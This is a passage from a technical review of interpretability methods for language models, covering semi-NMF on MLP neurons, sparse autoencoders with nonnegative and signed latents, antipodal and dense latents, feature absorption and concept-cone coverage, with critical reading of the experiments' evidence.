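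Semi-NMF isn't identifiable even with two directions. The wider pair in the first section belongs to a family of pairs, p₁ − rp₂ and p₂ − rp₁ with 0 ≤ r < 1, that all fit the data exactly. The input p₁ has codes 1/(1 − r²) and r/(1 − r²). For r = ½, the directions are (1,½,−½) and (−½,½,1), with codes 4/3 and 2/3. These directions are half as long as those in the first section. Only r = 0 satisfies NMF's constraints.

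A further rule has to choose, and the choice of rule matters. A sparsity penalty on the codes favors the parts. With directions of length 1, the codes of the three inputs add up to 5.66 for p₁ and p₂ and to 9.80 for r = ½. One could instead require sparse directions, say with at most two nonzero entries. This rules out r = ½ but leaves three exact solutions, apart from scale:

- p₁ and p₂
- p₁ and (−1,0,1)
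- p₂ and (1,0,−1)

In the second solution, p₂ is p₁ plus a change that turns the first neuron off and the third on. So directions can be contrasts even when they are sparse and their codes are nonnegative. A penalty on the codes would favor the parts here too, because the codes of the other two solutions add up to 8.49.

### Semi-NMF on language models

According to Barez and colleagues, an early application to transformers came in 2021, when Yun and colleagues factored the hidden states of the language model BERT using nonnegative codes and directions of either sign. They studied contextual word representations across layers and used the directions mainly for linguistic analysis.

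Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied semi-NMF to MLP neurons and tested whether the directions influence what the model writes. Each neuron j writes a fixed vector vⱼ to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation:

MLP output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

A direction d over the neurons therefore corresponds to the vector Σⱼ dⱼvⱼ in the residual stream. The entries of d show which neurons make up a feature, and the sum shows what the feature adds to the residual stream. An SAE trained on the residual stream gives only a vector in that stream, with no link to particular neurons.

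For their main tests, they sampled 20 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogs SAE features, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences about each. They recorded the MLP activations on every token of these 200 sentences in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small, and factored each layer separately with 100, 200, 300 or 400 directions. They used Ding and colleagues' updates from a random start, adding a small constant to ZᵀZ in the first update to keep the inversion stable.

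During fitting, they repeatedly kept only the 1 percent of entries with the largest absolute values in each direction and set the rest to zero. In Llama, this leaves about 143 of 14,336 neurons in each direction. They kept 5 percent for GPT-2, which has fewer neurons.

Shafran and colleagues chose semi-NMF partly because Lee and Seung had found that nonnegativity leads to a decomposition into parts. But many of the zeros in Lee and Seung's face patches came from requiring the directions to be nonnegative, and semi-NMF drops that requirement. Here the zeros come from the 1 percent rule, so the face experiment is little evidence that the nonnegative codes produce the small groups of neurons.

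### Detecting concepts

The first test asks whether a direction responds to the concept that its label names. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description based on the inputs with the largest codes, then five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. For each sentence, the researchers took the highest cosine similarity between the direction and the activations of any token. The concept detection score is

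log(average over fitting sentences / average over neutral sentences)

It is zero if the direction responds equally to both, and about 0.69 if the similarity is twice as high for the fitting sentences.

With 100 directions, more than three quarters of the features had positive scores in most cases. In Llama, the average score ranged from 0.48 in the last layer (a ratio of about 1.6) to 2.99 in the first (a ratio of about 20). Shafran and colleagues suggest that the first layer is easier to decompose because attention has not yet mixed as much context into each token. Using more directions usually raised the scores, but it lowered them in layer 12 of Gemma.

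They compared these features with public SAEs trained on MLP outputs and with small SAEs that they trained on the same 200 sentences. Semi-NMF generally did about as well as the public SAEs or better, and it beat the small ones. The comparison with the public SAEs may favor semi-NMF, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the sentences used to fit its directions and the sentences used to test them.

The score also provides little evidence about nonnegative codes. The codes help determine the directions and select the inputs for the descriptions, but the test replaces them with cosine similarity, which can be negative. One could score a PCA direction the same way after choosing which of its ends to describe.

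### Steering

The second test adds a direction to the activations while the model continues the prompt "I think that". Shafran and colleagues tried seven strengths, chosen by how much each changed the model's next-token distribution. They also tried each direction with its sign reversed, because some features may suppress a concept instead of promoting it. Eight continuations for each strength and sign gave 112 texts per feature.

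GPT-4o-mini rated each text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 on fluency. The main score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either is low. For example, a text rated 2 for the concept and 0.5 for fluency scores 0.8, while the arithmetic mean would be 1.25. Each feature received the score of its best combination of strength and sign. On 50 examples, the model's ratings agreed well with human ratings (rank correlation 0.8).

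Besides the SAEs, the test included difference-in-means, a supervised baseline. For each concept, the researchers generated 72 sentences that express it and 72 neutral ones, then subtracted the average representation of the neutral sentences from the average for the concept sentences. Barez and colleagues report that supervised methods often beat SAEs at steering when labeled data are available, so this is a demanding baseline. However, the resulting direction also includes anything else the 72 concept sentences have in common.

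In steering tests on Llama and Gemma, semi-NMF beat both kinds of SAE in every layer tested and often matched or beat difference-in-means. The steering comparison did not include GPT-2. The effects were modest. In Llama, semi-NMF's average score rose from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23, out of a possible 2, even though each feature could use the best of 14 settings. Steering in the first layer often made the text express the concept but damaged its fluency.

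### Merging features and amplifying weekdays

Shafran and colleagues then factored the directions themselves, using fewer directions each time:

A ≈ Z₀D₀, D₀ ≈ Z₁D₁, so A ≈ Z₀Z₁D₁

Each fine direction in D₀ becomes a nonnegative sum of coarser ones in D₁. The product Z₀Z₁ is also nonnegative and gives the amount of each coarse direction in an input. The sign constraint makes the hierarchy easier to read, because with signed codes a coarse feature could be part of a finer one by subtraction. After the separate factorizations, gradient descent adjusted all the levels together to reduce the remaining error.

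As the number of directions fell from 400 to 200, 100 and 50 on a set of 200 sentences about units of time, GPT-2 Small's features for single days merged into features for the middle and the end of the week, and then into a "day of week" feature. This is the reverse of feature splitting in SAEs, where a larger dictionary divides one feature into several.

They tested such hierarchies more broadly on 873 sentences about objects and their parts. For every coarse feature with at least two finer ones, they measured the share of the finer features' most promoted tokens that were also among the coarse feature's top 50. The share was 46 percent in Llama and 37 percent in Gemma, compared with 5 and 0 percent for unrelated features. They conclude that the hierarchies belong to the MLP and are not artifacts of semi-NMF, but the comparison doesn't establish this, because the method builds the finer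 directions from the coarser ones. Related directions therefore tend to be similar, and similar directions tend to promote the same tokens. Grouping the same directions by a signed factorization or by k-means would have been a better control.

The weekday experiment is more direct. The features for the seven days shared a core group of neurons, and each also had its own. The researchers separately amplified the shared neurons and each day's exclusive neurons in GPT-2 Large, again with the prompt "I think that". They then measured the change in the logits, the scores the model converts into next-token probabilities.

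| Amplified neurons | Change for the day itself | Average change for the other six days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | +2.0 | −0.8 |
| Tuesday | +0.5 | −2.7 |
| Wednesday | +2.5 | −3.1 |
| Thursday | +4.5 | −0.6 |
| Friday | +1.3 | −2.4 |
| Saturday | +2.4 | −0.3 |
| Sunday | +2.6 | −1.2 |

Amplifying the shared neurons raised all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying a day's exclusive neurons raised that day and lowered almost all the others. The exceptions were adjacent days, with Thursday's neurons raising Wednesday by 0.6 and Saturday's raising Sunday by 0.7.

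This is good evidence that the neuron groups have the effects their labels predict, but weaker evidence for a purely additive picture. The codes that identified these neurons were nonnegative, but the neurons' effects on the output have both signs. Tuesday's neurons raised "Tuesday" by only 0.5 and lowered the other days by an average of 2.7, so they distinguish Tuesday mainly by suppressing the other days. A shared group plus groups that favor one day over the others resembles the SVD of the small example, which gave a common pattern (1,2,1) and a contrast (1,0,−1).

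### What the sign constraint contributed

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses the method to remove knowledge from language models. It factors MLP activations on sentences with and without a concept, finds the features specific to the concept, and erases them by editing the MLP's weights. It calls the decomposition purely additive because the codes are nonnegative, which means directions are never subtracted. But the directions have signed entries, so two active ones can still cancel on a neuron, as (1,½,−½) and (−½,½,1) do when they rebuild p₁.

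Standard SAEs have the same sign constraint as semi-NMF, so the constraint can't explain why semi-NMF outperformed them. Unlike semi-NMF, the small SAEs had to learn an encoder, and 200 sentences were probably too few for that. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 of these SAEs, each with 100 latents, and compared 2,520 checkpoints. Weak sparsity settings left latents active on too many inputs, and strong ones left many latents that were never active. The researchers acknowledge that the small dataset made training unstable. These SAEs are therefore a weak baseline, despite the wide search for good settings.

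The public SAEs had plenty of training data, but their directions described MLP outputs instead of groups of neurons, and the researchers tested a random sample of 100 latents per layer. A dictionary of 100 directions fitted to 20 concepts may contain broader features than a large general dictionary, and broad features may be easier to express in a short continuation.

The steering test can't show the main benefit of nonnegative codes either. Nonnegative codes determine which sign of a direction represents the feature, but the test tries both signs and keeps the better result. Semi-NMF would therefore score the same if it returned every direction with the wrong sign, as long as the descriptions stayed the same.

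Shafran and colleagues did vary the initialization and the sparsity of the directions. Average scores were similar whether they started from k-means, the SVD or random values, although k-means needed fewer than half as many iterations as a random start. The three starts could still have found different directions, because semi-NMF has many equally good solutions. Sparsity had a clearer effect on the scores. The table gives the steering scores in Llama for different shares of entries kept in each direction.

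| Entries kept | Layer 0 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 23 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 5 percent | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 10 percent | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The sparsest directions steered best in all five layers. There was no such pattern for concept detection, and in layer 12 the detection score rose from 0.81 to 1.03 as the share of neurons in each direction increased from 1 to 10 percent. Restricting each feature to a few neurons therefore probably explains part of the steering result.

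No corresponding experiment tested the sign rule. Such a test could keep the data, the 1 percent rule and the number of directions, and replace the multiplicative update of Z with least squares, which allows negative codes. The outcome isn't obvious. If directions don't have to be sparse, Gillis and Kumar's theorem shows that one extra direction compensates for the sign constraint. But that direction is minus the sum of all the others, so with 99 directions of 143 neurons each it could involve most of the layer, which the 1 percent rule forbids. Adding the negative of every direction instead would keep them sparse but double their number. The sign constraint may therefore matter more when directions must be sparse.

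The version Shafran and colleagues presented at ACL in July 2026 also leaves out PCA and ICA, because earlier studies had found them worse than SAEs in causal tests. Barez and colleagues describe a benchmark in which PCA did worse than most methods at both steering and concept detection. These results suggest PCA would do poorly here too, but that wouldn't show that negative codes are harmful, because ordinary PCA is also orthogonal and dense.

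*DUNE* (2026) evaluates PCA, semi-NMF and SAEs with the same measures of reconstruction and of single units. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sign rule either, because its semi-NMF also has a sparsity penalty on the codes and eight times as many directions as the activations have dimensions, while PCA can have at most one per dimension. Semi-NMF is hard to scale because the algorithm keeps the codes of all tokens in memory while fitting, which limited *DUNE* to a sample of 400,000 tokens. Shafran and colleagues used at most 400 directions in their benchmarks and left dictionaries with thousands of features to later work.

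Some evidence suggests that part of PCA's problem is how people interpret its components. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) compared methods on text embeddings of posts from a Reddit forum. It treated the positive and negative ends of each principal component as separate features, which turned 64 components into 128 nonnegative features without constraining signs during fitting. Of these, 76 matched an SAE feature one to one, 44 corresponded to splits or merges of SAE features, and only 8 had no counterpart. However, these were embeddings of whole posts, not MLP activations, and a match doesn't show that either feature is faithful.

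The case for leaving out ICA has also weakened. Barez and colleagues report that Liu and Han (2026) brought ICA close to SAE performance and attributed its earlier results to implementations poorly suited to neural activations. *ICA Lens* (2026) finds that many ICA components have a related direction in a public SAE for the same model and layer. When the overlap is high, the SAE latent is often active on the token where the ICA component is strongest. The comparison ignores the sign of the direction, so an ICA component can match an SAE latent that represents only one of its two ends.

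## Sparse autoencoders with nonnegative latents: splitting, pairing and absorption

Unlike semi-NMF, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't have to keep the codes of all tokens in memory, so it can learn from far more data. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a small language model with one MLP layer of 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents.

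Researchers gave sparse autoencoders more latents than the network has neurons because of superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. With so many latents, many different codes reconstruct an activation equally well, so a sparsity penalty is needed to select among them. Most latents in a code must therefore be zero, and none may be negative. Some latents come in opposite pairs, broad concepts split into narrower ones, and some latents stay off on inputs that fit their description. Each of these patterns could result from the network itself, the nonnegativity constraint or the sparsity penalty.

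### One step of sparse coding

For an activation a, the standard SAE computes a code z and a reconstruction â:

z = ReLU((a − c)W + b)

â = zD + c

W and b are the encoder's weights and bias. The rule and the loss are the same as in the first section, except for the second bias, c. This bias moves the tip of the cone from the origin to c, so the codes describe departures from c.

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive this encoder from sparse coding. With a fixed dictionary, sparse coding looks for the z that minimizes

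½‖a − c − zD‖² + λR(z)

where R is a sparsity penalty. The proximal gradient method alternates between two operations. It takes a step that lowers the squared error, which gives some vector u, and then replaces u with the v that minimizes ½‖v − u‖² + λR(v). This v stays close to u but has a lower penalty. If the code starts at zero and the step size is 1, then u = (a − c)Dᵀ.

An SAE stops after this first round. To compensate for stopping early, it replaces Dᵀ with trained weights W and adds a trained bias. The choice of R then determines the function at the end of the encoder:

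- If R is the sum of the codes and they must be nonnegative, each entry minimizes ½(v − u)² + λv. The solution is max(0, u − λ), which is ReLU with a shifted bias.
- If R counts the nonzero codes, keeping a positive u costs λ and dropping it costs ½u². The encoder should keep u only if it is at least √(2λ). This function is JumpReLU.
- If at most k codes may be nonzero, the encoder should keep the k largest entries. This is TopK.

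Each of these sparsity rules also has a version without the sign constraint. The table shows the output of both versions for u = (1.5, 0.4, −2), with λ = ½ and k = 2.

| Sparsity rule | With z ≥ 0 | Either sign allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the size of the codes | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, −1.5) |
| Penalty on the number of nonzero codes | (1.5, 0, 0) | (1.5, 0, −2) |
| At most k nonzero codes | (1.5, 0.4, 0) | (1.5, 0, −2) |

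The largest entry in absolute value is −2, and all three nonnegative versions discard it. TopK does so even without an explicit ReLU because it ranks entries by their signed value. Zhu and colleagues note that k is usually so small that at least k entries are positive, which makes the ReLU redundant. The dictionary needs another latent with the opposite direction to represent what the −2 stood for.

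One round of the method rarely gives the best code. For example, if the parts (1,1,0) and (0,1,1) are scaled to length 1, the best code for the input (1,1,0) is (1.41, 0). The first step gives u = (1.41, 0.71) because the parts overlap. Trained encoder weights can correct this for two directions, but they generally can't correct every overlap when there are more latents than neurons.

Bricken and colleagues accepted this weakness partly because they worried that a stronger method might find features that the network can't access. *Compute Optimal Inference* later tested stronger alternatives on GPT-2.

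*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that latents from full sparse coding were about as interpretable as those from a standard SAE, with median scores near 0.6. An encoder with an extra hidden layer reached 0.83. The choice of encoder can therefore greatly affect interpretability, apart from any effect of signs.

### Why designers chose nonnegative latents

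Many features seem to be either absent or present to some degree. A passage can contain more or less Korean text, but a negative amount has no obvious meaning. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, describes the nonnegativity constraint as a common but non-essential choice that reflects the idea that components contribute in one direction.

ReLU was also suitable because it produces exact zeros and makes the encoder resemble an MLP layer. Bricken and colleagues considered this resemblance an advantage because the encoder should then be about as good as the network at recovering features from superposition. Nonnegative codes also fit the usual way of labeling features, which is to examine the inputs with the largest codes. Those inputs would show only one end of a signed feature.

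### The first comparisons with PCA and ICA

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) compared SAEs with PCA, ICA, random directions and the individual entries of the residual stream. They mainly studied two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and scored 150 features per method.

GPT-4 described each feature from five of its most activating text fragments, and GPT-3.5 predicted the activations on five other such fragments and five random ones. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

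SAE latents scored far higher than all the alternatives in the early layers. ICA, the best alternative, did about as well in layer 4, and the SAE had almost no advantage in the final layer. These results are three years old, and the newer ICA implementations described in the previous section have narrowed the gap further.

The comparison leaves the effect of the sign rule unclear. Cunningham and colleagues set negative values to zero for random directions and individual entries, but they don't mention doing so for PCA and ICA. If the PCA and ICA values kept their signs, a description based on a component's positive values also had to predict its negative ones. The paper reports that the SAE's ability to respond to only part of a direction didn't explain its higher scores. Dictionaries with fewer latents than the residual stream has dimensions also scored well, so the advantage didn't depend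 on a large dictionary.

A second experiment separates sparsity from nonnegativity more clearly. The model completed sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the answer is a name mentioned earlier. The researchers also ran the model on a version of each sentence with a different name, copied the codes of selected features from that run into the run on the original sentence, and measured how closely the two runs' predictions then matched. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, editing SAE latents produced as close a match as editing PCA components, but required fewer features and smaller edits.

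An SAE trained without the sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage. Its ReLU still made the codes nonnegative, so nonnegativity alone wasn't enough to isolate the relevant information in a few features. The experiment doesn't show whether sparse codes that allow negative values would have worked equally well.

### Two latents for one axis

Suppose a direction d carries a variable x, such as how positive or negative a review is, spread evenly between −1 and 1. Three codes can reconstruct xd exactly:

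| Code | Latents | Average penalty ‖z‖₁ |
|---|---|---|
| x, with direction d | 1 | ½ |
| x + 1, with direction d and bias −d | 1 | 1 |
| max(0, x) and max(0, −x), with directions d and −d | 2 | ½ |

The sign constraint rules out only the first code, which uses a single signed latent. A single nonnegative latent can still represent x with the help of the bias, but it is then active almost all the time, so the pair incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. Sign splitting therefore results from the constraint and the penalty together. One shifted latent would be enough if there were no penalty, and one signed latent would incur no larger a penalty than the pair if negative values were allowed.

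Zhu and colleagues argue that this splitting fragments concepts such as male and female, which they regard as opposite ends of one axis. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares nonnegative and signed latents on artificial data made from k pairs of opposite features that never occur together. The nonnegative SAE used 2k latents, while the signed one needed only k.

But two opposite latents can also be correct. A network may store two unrelated sparse features in opposite directions because they rarely occur together. Shi and colleagues explain that a decoder with ReLU can recover both features almost perfectly as they become rarer, whereas any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A signed latent would merge two such features into one. The activations look the same whether the axis represents one variable or two, so distinguishing the two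 cases requires examining how later layers use it.

### When one latent becomes two

Dorrell calculated how many latents an ideal SAE gives a single variable, ignoring the encoder's limitations and letting the penalty weight λ approach zero. With one latent on each side of the bias c, the average penalty is the average distance |x − c|, which is smallest when c is the median of x.

If x is at its minimum more than half the time, the median equals that minimum, so no values fall below the median and one latent is enough. If x is above its minimum more than half the time, the median is also above the minimum, and the code needs a second latent for values below the median.

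For example, suppose x is zero with probability 0.2 and otherwise spread evenly between 0 and 1. One latent with c = 0 has an average penalty of 0.40. Moving c to the median, 0.375, and using two latents lowers the average to about 0.29. If x is instead zero with probability 0.6, the median is zero and one latent is best.

So even a variable that is never negative can produce an antipodal pair of latents, one meaning "more than usual" and the other "less than usual", although the underlying feature has no opposite. The energy-minimizing networks discussed earlier switched similarly between ON cells alone and ON–OFF pairs, but at a different threshold.

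Dorrell proved that two nonnegative latents are always enough to encode one variable, so a cluster of very high values doesn't need its own latent. When he optimized ten nonnegative latents to encode one variable, only two became active.

### Dense latents in Gemma

Most SAE latents are active on few tokens, but some are active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens. Researchers have suspected that these dense latents are training failures and have tried to suppress them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined them in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, mainly using public JumpReLU SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B.

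They measured whether latent i has an opposite partner with the antipodality score

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

where wᵢ contains the latent's encoder weights and dᵢ is its decoder direction. If both cosines are −0.95, the score is about 0.90. Two nearly identical latents would also score high, but Sun and colleagues checked for such duplicates and found none.

Most latents active on more than 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9. Dense latents also tended to form pairs in TopK SAEs trained on Gemma and GPT-2, so the pairing isn't specific to JumpReLU.

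To find out whether the density comes from the model, they removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents of a layer 25 SAE from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the dense latents reappeared. They got the same result with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Training the original SAEs for longer didn't make the dense latents disappear.

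This is strong evidence that the frequently active signal is in the model, but not that the model divides it in two, because removing the subspace removes both halves. The one-variable calculation explains the division, and according to Dorrell, the pairs disappear when latents are allowed to be negative.

That calculation penalizes the size of the codes, whereas JumpReLU and TopK limit the number of active latents. The pair can still have an advantage under such a limit if the variable is often close to its middle value, because both latents can then stay off with little loss of accuracy, while a single shifted latent would have to stay on.

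### Pairs with a measured function

Some pairs carry information that the model has been shown to use. In layer 25, the combined activation of one pair correlated strongly with the entropy of the model's output, which is higher when the model is less certain about the next token. The pair's directions lie mostly in a part of the residual stream that has little direct effect on which token the model predicts.

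Sun and colleagues found that removing the pair's direction lowered the entropy, but much less when they held the final normalization fixed. This suggests that the direction affects entropy by changing the length of the residual stream. When the stream is longer, normalization shrinks the other components more, which makes the predictions less certain.

Other dense latents track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Sun and colleagues detected them by projecting the residual stream onto each latent's direction instead of using the latents' activations. They reasoned that the direction carries the position whether or not the latent is above its threshold. The projection gives a signed value, so it in effect undoes the split that the SAE introduced.

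A pair's meaning can also depend on the text. One layer 12 pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model toward one latent or the other and had a language model judge whether the continuation resembled the passages where that latent had been active.

For several pairs, steering usually changed the topic as predicted, with success rates of 76.5 and 81.5 percent for two of them. For the casino pair, the judge rated 71 percent of the continuations unclear when it compared them with examples from other texts, and 4 percent when the examples came from the same text. The direction seems to distinguish between the current topics of a text, so neither latent has a fixed label.

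One antipodal pair of latents consistently reproduced most of the first principal component, with a cosine similarity above 0.75. PCA would return this axis as one signed direction, but the SAE split it in two because its latents can't be negative. Sun and colleagues couldn't readily interpret the latents most aligned with this component, and changing the sparsity or dictionary size didn't remove them.

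They could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. They also caution that the directions may be mixtures. Dense latents are so often active together that sparsity does little to determine their directions, and several rotated sets of directions can reconstruct the same subspace.

### A condition for optimal dictionaries

For dictionaries with more than one variable, Dorrell derived a condition that every optimal solution must satisfy. Let rⱼ be the code of latent j divided by its average over the data, and let θᵢⱼ be the angle between the directions of latents i and j. For every latent i,

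(1 − cos θᵢ₁, …, 1 − cos θᵢₖ) ∈ conv{(r₁, …, rₖ) : zᵢ = 0}

The right side is the convex hull of the normalized codes on all inputs where latent i is off. For two latents, the condition is that 1 − cos θᵢⱼ lies between the smallest and largest values of rⱼ on those inputs. So the other latents must vary enough while latent i is off, and the amount required depends on the angles between their directions.

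The condition comes from testing small changes to the code. Each change mixes a little of the other latents' activity into latent i, shifts the result so that no code is negative, and readjusts the directions. If the condition fails, some such change lowers the loss, so the dictionary can't be optimal.

An antipodal pair easily meets the condition. Its cosine is −1, so the threshold, 1 − cos θ, is 2. When x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the code max(0, x) averages ¼ and reaches 1, four times its average, while the opposite latent is off. For two latents with perpendicular directions, the threshold is only 1. Latents that keep their full range while the others are off meet the condition whatever their directions. This property is a variant of the range independence discussed earlier.

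### Dogs and labradors

The condition fails for a general feature and a special case of it. Suppose one latent means "dog" and another means "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so r for "labrador" is zero on those inputs. The condition then requires 1 − cos θ = 0, so both latents must have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain two different latents with these meanings.

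A small calculation shows what replaces them. Let the network represent an ordinary dog as g and a labrador as g + l, where g and l are perpendicular and have length 1. These two dictionaries reconstruct both perfectly:

| Directions | Penalty for an ordinary dog | Penalty for a labrador |
|---|---|---|
| g and l | 1 | 2 |
| g and (g + l)/√2 | 1 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty. Its first latent is active on every dog except labradors, and its second latent represents everything about a labrador, including that it is a dog, which is an example of feature absorption. Dorrell mentions a known case in which a latent for words starting with S stays off on the word "short" because a latent for that word has absorbed the information.

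The condition also helps explain feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found that in larger dictionaries, a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into latents for digits, letters and encoded ASCII text. The narrow latents are mutually exclusive, so they satisfy the condition if their directions are perpendicular and all of them are sometimes off together. Dorrell treats absorption as the same process with a leftover category, such as "dogs that have no latent of their own".

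Neither effect requires nonnegative codes. If a code reconstructs a − c exactly with directions of length 1, the triangle inequality gives

‖a − c‖ ≤ Σ|zᵢ|

whatever the signs of the codes. A single latent along a − c reaches this minimum. For the labrador, the minimum is √2, which the absorbing dictionary already attains, so allowing negative codes can't improve on it. A limit on the number of active latents also favors absorption, because the labrador then needs one latent instead of two. Nonnegativity without any sparsity rule would give no reason to prefer either dictionary.

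The network in this example represents every dog with the direction g, but the sparsity penalty keeps the autoencoder from learning a separate "dog" latent. The missing latent is therefore poor evidence that a network doesn't represent dogs as a general category.

Leaving out a latent for a special case can also distort the latent for the general one. If the dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, the best direction for dogs tilts from the dog direction g toward the labrador direction l. When one in four dogs is a labrador and there is no penalty, least squares gives approximately g + 0.3l. Dorrell derived a related condition for what a dictionary leaves in its reconstruction error, which shows that this tilt can occur even when the missing feature is perpendicular to the dog direction.

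### How far splitting goes

The same inequality explains why latents keep splitting as a dictionary grows. If an input activates two latents, a new latent aligned with that input can represent it with a lower loss. Dorrell shows that when the number of latents is unlimited, giving every data point its own latent is an optimal solution.

If several data points lie on the same ray from c, they can share one latent, so fewer latents are enough. In the limit of small λ, the best c is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. With a larger λ, data points within a distance λ of c can have no active latents.

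Dorrell tested this on cross-shaped two-dimensional data. Only four of the 30 available latents became active, one for each arm. Signed codes would need only two, one for each line. The penalty causes the split into separate directions, and nonnegativity doubles their number when data lie on both sides of c. The number of latents in a large SAE therefore doesn't estimate how many concepts the network has.

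### A test on GPT-2

Dorrell checked the condition on a public SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. On 65,024 tokens of the kind of web text used for training, about 3,700 latents were active often enough to test. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition. A looser cutoff gave 77 million pairs, and none of those violated it either.

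He then applied the same SAE to activations from other layers:

| Layer | Variance left unexplained | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3 |

The violations show that an SAE doesn't satisfy the condition automatically. But the pairwise test detects strict hierarchies and can miss approximate ones, because a single token on which "labrador" is active and "dog" is off can be enough for the pair to pass. Layers 7 and 9 had no violations even though the SAE explained them much less well than layer 8. The result is good evidence that this SAE contains no strict hierarchies among its frequently active latents, but weak evidence that its dictionary is optimal.

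Violations appeared on French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and computer code, but not on English Wikipedia. In the training text, one latent responded to foreign expressions inside English passages, such as "résumé", and was hardly ever active at the same time as a latent for words like "as". On French text, the foreign-expression latent was active very widely, including every time the "as" latent was active.

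An even stranger pair appeared on code, where a latent for stray spaces in prose became active on indentation and a latent for islands and beaches was active only within that indentation. These hierarchies were absent from the training data, so someone who uses an SAE on unfamiliar text can't assume that its latents' labels still apply. Dorrell suggests using the condition to detect a mismatch, since checking it takes little compute.

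### Concepts as cones

Nonnegative codes also make it possible to compare dictionaries by their cones. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, compared SAEs with concept bottleneck models. These are classifiers that first predict human-labeled concepts, such as the color of a bird's wing, and then use the predictions to choose a class. Each concept has a weight vector v and a score between 0 and 1, so these models' codes are also nonnegative.

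For each v, they looked for nonnegative amounts α of the SAE's directions that minimize

‖v − αD‖² + λ‖α‖₁

Coverage is the total squared length of the reconstructions αD divided by that of the vectors v. It is close to 1 if the SAE's cone contains the human concepts and a sparse combination can reproduce them.

They also measured how well a linear function of the SAE's codes predicts the concept scores (R²), how well the 20 strongest concepts agree on each image after matching latents to concepts (F1), and how strongly single latents correlate with single concepts (alignment). The table compares trained TopK SAEs with untrained, random ones for three vision networks on ImageNet photographs.

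| Network | SAE | Coverage | R² | F1 | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | trained | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 | random | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| ViT | trained | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| ViT | random | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| DINOv2 | trained | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| DINOv2 | random | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Training improved every measure except coverage, which was much higher for the random SAEs. Rocchi and colleagues attribute this to the lack of structure in random directions and warn against using coverage alone.

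Random cones are so large because random directions can surround the origin, and nonnegative combinations of directions that do so reach every point in the space. If the random directions have no preferred side, the chance that they surround the origin is one half when there are twice as many directions as dimensions, as in these experiments, and it approaches 1 as more are added. The cone of a large dictionary may therefore cover the whole space, leaving sparsity as the only limit on what the codes can represent.

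Low coverage can also be misleading because v is a set of weights for reading a concept, while an SAE's directions describe what each latent adds to the activation. In the three-neuron example, the weights (1,0,0) give the exact amount of (1,1,0), and (0,0,1) gives the exact amount of (0,1,1). But a dictionary containing only these two parts, (1,1,0) and (0,1,1), covers half of the squared length of each set of weights, even with λ = 0. This may be one reason the trained SAEs had low coverage but high R².

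The F1 scores better indicate how closely the latents match human concepts, and they are low even after training. They also depend on which concepts people chose to label.

On photographs of birds, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had a coverage of 0.73 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.25 for TopK SAEs, though TopK had a slightly higher F1. Letting more latents be active in TopK SAEs raised coverage, R² and F1 but made individual latent directions less similar to individual concept directions. All these SAEs have nonnegative codes, so the differences come from how they enforce sparsity.

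## Sparse autoencoders with signed latents: what changes without the constraint

All the SAEs in the previous section have nonnegative latents, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the sign constraint. In October 2025, Zhu and colleagues trained SAEs without the constraint and reported better reconstruction, probing and steering. Other groups have since built signed SAEs, and one compared its SAE with a nonnegative one twice as wide.

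### One latent for "man" and "woman"

Zhu and colleagues object to nonnegative latents because they split a single axis, such as male to female, in two. As evidence that such axes exist, they cite word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". They also suspect that ignoring negative values is one reason SAEs have steered less well than difference-in-means, which uses examples of both ends of a concept.

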